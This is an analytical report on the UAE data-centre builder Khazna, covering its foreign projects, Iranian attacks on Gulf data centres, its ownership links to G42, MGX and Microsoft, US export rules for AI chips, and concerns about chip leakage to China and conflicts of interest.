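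Stargate UAE is not on MEED's list. Reuters puts the cost of the full gigawatt at $30 billion and Epoch AI at $37.9 billion, but neither breaks that down by who is paying.

Using government land also reduces the capital Khazna has to raise. At Mafraq, it is building on state land that it leases from the Abu Dhabi Investment Office under a *musataha*, a long lease that allows the tenant to build.

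### Projects outside the UAE

In October 2025 Khazna announced plans to add more than 1 GW by 2030. More than 400 MW of that would be abroad, in countries including Saudi Arabia and Italy, according to w.media's *Khazna Data Centers to develop 200 MW AI-ready data center*.

That project, a 200 MW site in Dammam, would supply up to half of the foreign total. Harmoodi said in October 2025 that work in Saudi Arabia had begun, and Khazna has since appointed a manager for the country. But MENA Tech reported that the timetable, financial terms and exact location were undisclosed, so outsiders cannot tell whether Khazna has signed a contractor or a tenant.

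Khazna's work in Italy is at an earlier stage. Khazna is one of several companies that have together committed to a 2 GW data-centre programme there, according to EnterpriseAM's *e& successfully exists Khazna*. Harmoodi described Khazna's work in Italy and France as "design projects". Neither account mentions a building contract or a customer.

Khazna is also developing a data centre in Egypt, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Khazna breaks ground on two data centers in Abu Dhabi*. It has only considered expanding to Greece, Cyprus and several Asian countries, including India and Malaysia. Middle East AI News also lists data-centre deals in Kenya and India, but attributes them to G42, and Khazna may not be involved.

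### The war with Iran

In February 2026 war broke out between Iran and the United States and Israel. Iran responded to American and Israeli airstrikes by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, and some hit data centres. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that attacks in March damaged two Amazon Web Services sites in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still not back to normal in September. In July, satellite images showed damage to two Amazon data centres in Bahrain after Iran said it had aimed missiles at them.

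Iran has also threatened the Abu Dhabi campus directly. In April its armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed its location on a map. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the map was accurate. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and had also been attacked.

Work on the campus continued. Bloomberg's sources said the companies took steps to protect workers at the height of the war, and Khazna said it had seen no slowdown in customer demand or confidence. The first phase slipped from the third quarter of 2026 to the fourth, but neither Khazna nor G42 has blamed the war. Khazna had also missed construction deadlines before the war.

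The war may change the rest of the campus more. Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising the 5 GW plan, and four of them said it would probably become a network of data centres around the country. Officials were considering underground buildings, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data. The first gigawatt would stay where it is, with added protection against attack from the air. Other likely measures included interceptors for drones and missiles, blast-resistant concrete, and more backup power and cooling. G42 replied that work was "progressing as planned" and that the details were under continuous review. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to a decision, or how it would affect costs and dates.

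Spreading the remaining 4 GW across several sites would lose some of the advantage of putting chips close together, but not necessarily much. A few sites of several hundred megawatts each could still hold very large clusters, and different tenants do not need to share a site. Khazna would also have to find land, power and cooling for each site, and protect them all.

Foreign tenants may be hard to replace. Winston Ma, a New York University professor who invests in AI, told Bloomberg that Gulf funds can pay for the buildings and the electricity. But he warned that the projects could end up as expensive property with no servers if they don't get long-term commitments from Western hyperscalers and clarity on American rules.

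## Khazna's place among MGX, Microsoft and the UAE state

Khazna can build data halls and find power for them, but it has little say over which computers go inside. The US government decides who in the UAE may have the most advanced AI chips. The main customers for those chips are American companies, some of which have their own agreements with Khazna's parent, G42.

| Part of the chain | Owner | In charge | Not published |
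|---|---|---|---|
| Khazna's buildings | Khazna, which has G42 as majority shareholder and MGX and Silver Lake as minority shareholders | Hassan Alnaqbi, chief executive | Size of the minority stakes; terms of the leases |
| G42 | Mubadala, Microsoft, Silver Lake and others | Sheikh Tahnoun, chairman; Peng Xiao, chief executive | Full list of shareholders |
| MGX | Mubadala and G42 are the founding partners | Sheikh Tahnoun, chairman; Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi, chief executive | What it paid for its share of Khazna |
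| Microsoft's chips in the UAE | Microsoft | Microsoft | What it pays Khazna in rent |
| Stargate UAE's chips | Probably G42 | OpenAI and Oracle, as operators | Who owns the buildings; who pays rent to whom |

e&'s exit in 2025 changed which government has a stake in Khazna. The federal government had owned part of it through e&. The public interest that remains belongs mainly to the emirate of Abu Dhabi, through Mubadala's shares in G42 and through MGX.

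### MGX

Abu Dhabi's council for AI and advanced technology announced MGX on 11 March 2024, seven weeks after the UAE's president set up the council. The UAE Embassy's *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls Mubadala and G42 the "foundational partners". A Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Malaysia said MGX would start with new capital from Abu Dhabi's government, while Mubadala and G42 would keep their existing investments. Khazna therefore stayed with G42, and MGX bought a stake in Khazna a year later.

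Sheikh Tahnoun chaired MGX's second board meeting, with Khaldoon Al Mubarak of Mubadala as vice chairman, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office. The others who attended were Peng Xiao, Al Idrissi, the lawyer Martin Edelman and Jassim Al Zaabi, who heads Abu Dhabi's finance department. Everyone at the meeting except Al Idrissi also sits on G42's board. So although MGX and G42 are separate companies, MGX is unlikely to act as an independent check on G42 at Khazna.

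*American National Security FOR SALE*, by Democrats on the US Senate's banking committee, goes further and describes MGX as "owned and controlled" by Sheikh Tahnoun. His chairmanship supports the claim of control, but the official account of MGX's founding does not support the claim of personal ownership.

By July 2026 MGX had raised $49 billion for its first fund, according to *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The fund had invested in 14 companies, including Khazna, OpenAI, SpaceX, TikTok and the North American business of Vantage Data Centers. MGX has also invested in Anthropic.

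MGX's largest data-centre deal is in the United States, where it joined a group that agreed in October 2025 to buy all of Aligned Data Centers. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Represents AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP), MGX, and BlackRock's Global Infrastructure Partners* (2025) put Aligned's value at about $40 billion. That figure includes debt, so it is not comparable with the AED 20 billion ($5.5 billion) that e&'s sale implied for Khazna's shares. The seller, Macquarie (2026), announced on 21 July 2026 that the sale had closed. Aligned had 51 campuses by then. Microsoft, Nvidia, MGX and BlackRock are among the founders of another of the buyers, the AI Infrastructure Partnership. Microsoft is therefore MGX's partner in an American data-centre business as well as a fellow investor in the G42 group.

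Kruppa and Gardizy's *UAE Fund MGX Quietly Becomes One of the Biggest Data Center Financiers* reports that MGX was to be Aligned's biggest shareholder. MGX's minority stake in Khazna may matter less than it seems, because MGX and Khazna's majority owner have the same chairman. A more practical difference between Aligned and Khazna is that chips for Aligned's American sites need no export licence, while Khazna's tenants need US permission for theirs.

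In October 2025 Al Idrissi told The National (2025) that MGX's infrastructure platforms included "Vantage, Aligned, Khazna and the AI Campus". He listed the Abu Dhabi campus separately from Khazna, so MGX may have invested in it directly. If so, a company other than Khazna may own some of the buildings there, even though Khazna is developing the first phase.

### Microsoft as shareholder and customer

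Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The Associated Press' *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024) quotes Microsoft as saying it worked out the deal "in close consultation with both the UAE and U.S. governments". The investment made Microsoft an indirect part-owner of Khazna. Microsoft's later account of its UAE spending gives the amount invested but not the percentage of G42 it bought, so the size of its indirect stake in Khazna is unclear.

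The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite the name, Microsoft describes it as a binding framework between two private companies, drawn up in consultation with both governments and members of both parties in Congress. It commits them to meet or exceed US standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection and customer identity checks. According to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, Microsoft also gained the right to audit how G42 used its technology.

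The obvious weakness is that Microsoft polices a company it owns shares in and does business with. But Microsoft could lose its own permission to ship chips to the UAE if there were a serious breach, so it has a strong reason to enforce the agreement.

Microsoft plans to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE from 2023 to the end of 2029, including the $1.5 billion for G42. Just over $7.3 billion of the total was for the years to the end of 2025. More than $10.1 billion of the total is for data centres and their equipment, with $4.6 billion before 2026 and $5.5 billion from 2026 onwards. Microsoft does not say how much of this is for chips, its own buildings or leased space, and its account does not mention Khazna.

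In November 2025, the same week Microsoft published those figures, Microsoft and G42 announced a 200 MW expansion of UAE data centre capacity, which Khazna was to deliver. The expansion would make Microsoft one of Khazna's largest tenants. Stargate UAE's first phase has the same capacity, but its customer is OpenAI.

Microsoft had licences for far fewer chips than 200 MW could run. It counts its chips in equivalents of the A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020. Under the Biden administration it built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE, and in September 2025 the Trump administration approved the equivalent of 60,400 more, as GB300s. A GB300 is about eight times as fast as an A100, so if Microsoft converted by raw speed, the second batch was only about 7,500 actual chips, which would need roughly 15 MW. Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* notes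 that the September licences were the first of their kind for the UAE under Trump.

Microsoft uses the chips to run models from OpenAI, Anthropic, open-source developers and itself, and it decides who gets an account.

### Why the chips need American permission

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to certain groups of countries. Until July 2026 the UAE was in one of those groups, D:4, which concerns missile technology. American officials also feared that China would obtain or use chips through the UAE.

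The Biden administration had planned to cap the number of advanced chips that countries such as the UAE could receive. In May 2025 the Trump administration dropped that plan and agreed an AI partnership with the UAE. Middle East AI News' *New US-UAE agreement sure to accelerate G42's US plans* repeats press reports that the UAE would be able to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. The Senate Banking Democrats put G42's share at a fifth, or 100,000 a year.

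Actual permission came more slowly. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reported that the US had left G42 out of the first approved exports, and that G42 responded that it could safely house and own such chips. In November 2025, the US approved 35,000 GB300s for G42, about a third of its reported yearly share. G42 (2025) said the approval would speed up Stargate UAE.

The US attached security conditions to this access. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reports a State Department statement supporting continued UAE access "with demonstrable security compliance". The department said G42's "Regulated Technology Environment", a set of controls for American technology, was already operating. G42 and its American partners were also working on a monitoring system called a "common operating picture". Jacob Helberg,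 an under secretary of state, told Congress in February 2026 that the system would let US officials check that nobody was using G42's chips in breach of export rules. TNW describes G42 as already building it that month, but after a meeting in late March the State Department said the partners were still "exploring" it, so it is too early to count it as a working safeguard.

### The July 2026 rule

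On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, which receives much more favourable treatment. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) still requires exporters to have a licence for AI chips unless BIS has approved both the company that finally receives the chips and everyone who will use them. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* corrects some press coverage that described the chips as licence-free for the whole country.

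BIS approved three sets of recipients at once:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations or government contractors
- G42, including its G42 Cloud business, and G42's cloud subsidiary Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, together with their subsidiaries

Khazna is not on the list. The rule extends the American companies' approval to their subsidiaries but does not do the same for G42. Microsoft can presumably still put its chips in a Khazna hall, since Microsoft receives and uses them while Khazna supplies the space. To buy advanced chips for itself, Khazna would probably need its own licence or approval. e&, which remained a major Khazna tenant after selling its shares, is not on the list either.

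MGX did not get licence-free access, but BIS said it intended to review applications involving MGX "favorably". The rule leaves in place restrictions on particular users and uses, and BIS still requires licences for companies with a Chinese parent, wherever they operate. The rule contains no explanation of how it applies to customers who rent computing time over the internet. In practice, much depends on how carefully cloud operators check who those customers are.

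G42's and Core42's approval expires on 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must become "U.S. companies", a term the rule does not define, or apply to BIS again. In September 2026, according to TNW, Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. G42 declined to comment. Although the chip rule does not mention Khazna, it may affect who owns it, because such a sale would also put Khazna under American majority ownership unless G42 separated it first.

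### G42 and China

Republicans as well as Democrats have raised concerns about G42's links to China. In January 2024, the Republican-led House select committee on China asked for export controls on G42. The next month, G42 said it had sold its investments in China. TNW reports that by the time Microsoft invested in April, G42 had also removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei and moved computing work to Microsoft's cloud.

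The Senate Banking Democrats doubt that G42 fully cut its ties to China. They point to reports that its Chinese holdings went to another investment firm, and cite a Bloomberg article that names the firm as Lunate, also of Abu Dhabi. If so, the investments stayed in Abu Dhabi after G42 gave them up. Helberg told Congress that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had cut its Chinese ties, and that the US had done thorough due diligence. Who is right depends partly on what counts as a tie. Removing Huawei's equipment reduces a security risk whoever owns the old investments, but moving the investments to another Abu Dhabi firm is weak evidence of a change in loyalty.

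The most serious allegation predates these changes. Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) recounts a *Financial Times* report on a 2022 US intelligence assessment. According to the assessment, G42 had given Huawei technology that China then used to improve two air-to-air missiles. G42 called the allegation "false and defamatory". The Senate Democrats say the technology was American, but they cite an article whose headline calls it "UAE technology". The assessment is not public, so outsiders cannot check either side's account.

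### Whether chips or access could leak

Supporters argue that the exports tie the UAE to American technology and give the US a say in how the UAE uses it. G42's removal of Huawei equipment is good evidence that this works, since G42 gave up a Chinese supplier to get something it wanted more. Talal Al Kaissi, chief executive of Core42, one of the companies that benefit from the July rule, argued that the rule would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

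But the UAE also wants to keep its relations with China. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, from the American think tank CSIS, calls the country "a critical test case" for dealing with states that seek to balance the United States and China. Critics fear that such a state could let China obtain chips or use them.

Stealing many GB300s from a Khazna building would require moving heavy, liquid-cooled racks past the landlord and the tenant, and inspectors could count what was left. A Chinese customer could use the chips remotely by renting computing time through a front company, without moving any hardware. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, which helps mainly against theft. Customer checks and G42's planned monitoring system matter more for remote use.

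The Senate Democrats' report cites no case of chips or computing time reaching China from a Khazna data centre. This is weak evidence at best that it hasn't happened, because outsiders have little means of detecting remote use and most of the advanced chips arrived only recently.

### One man's several offices

Sheikh Tahnoun, the official responsible for state security, also chairs Khazna's parent company, which raises the concern that a UAE security agency could seek a foreign tenant's data. The Microsoft agreement partly addresses this concern because it covers physical security and data protection. The monitoring system that Helberg described is less relevant because it looks for breaches of US export rules. Under the July rule, UAE security agencies may have advanced chips of their own.

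The argument in Washington is mainly about money. According to the Senate Democrats, Sheikh Tahnoun signed a deal to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, four days before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. A company associated with him paid about half a billion dollars. Xiao and Edelman then joined World Liberty's board. MGX later used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Democrats count ten US decisions since then that benefited the UAE, including the November 2025 chip approval. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the July rule "corrupt".

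Helberg denied that the UAE had obtained something it could not otherwise have had, saying the US wants to export AI chips. The Commerce Department justified the July rule by citing the UAE's defence partnership with the US and its support in the war with Iran. CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) notes that the rule contains no evidence that the World Liberty dealings influenced it.

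Officials rarely write improper motives into rules, so finding none there tells us little about whether they existed. The timing does not prove a bargain either, since the administration had commercial and military reasons to favour the UAE. The payments do establish a conflict of interest, because the president's family took money from a man whose companies needed the president's approval. Even if nobody acted improperly, this conflict is a risk for the company, because a later administration or Congress could look for reasons to withdraw the approvals Khazna's tenants rely on.

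### What control of Khazna gives G42

As majority shareholder, G42 can normally decide where Khazna builds, how it divides scarce power between sites, which tenants get the next hall and what rent they pay. MGX and Silver Lake may have negotiated vetoes over some of these decisions, but their agreements with G42 are not public. Khazna's staff also control entry to the buildings and run the power and cooling, so in a dispute Khazna could seriously harm a tenant by cutting off the electricity, even if the lease forbade it.

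Owning Khazna does not give G42 its tenants' chips, models or data. Microsoft still owns the computers it keeps in a Khazna hall, and someone with a key to the room would need to get past Microsoft's passwords and encryption. Physical access does make theft and tampering easier, so the tenant's own locks, cameras and staff matter.

G42 has more power where it does more than lease out data centres. It probably owns the chips at Stargate UAE, and it runs a cloud business through Core42, both of which it would keep if it sold Khazna.
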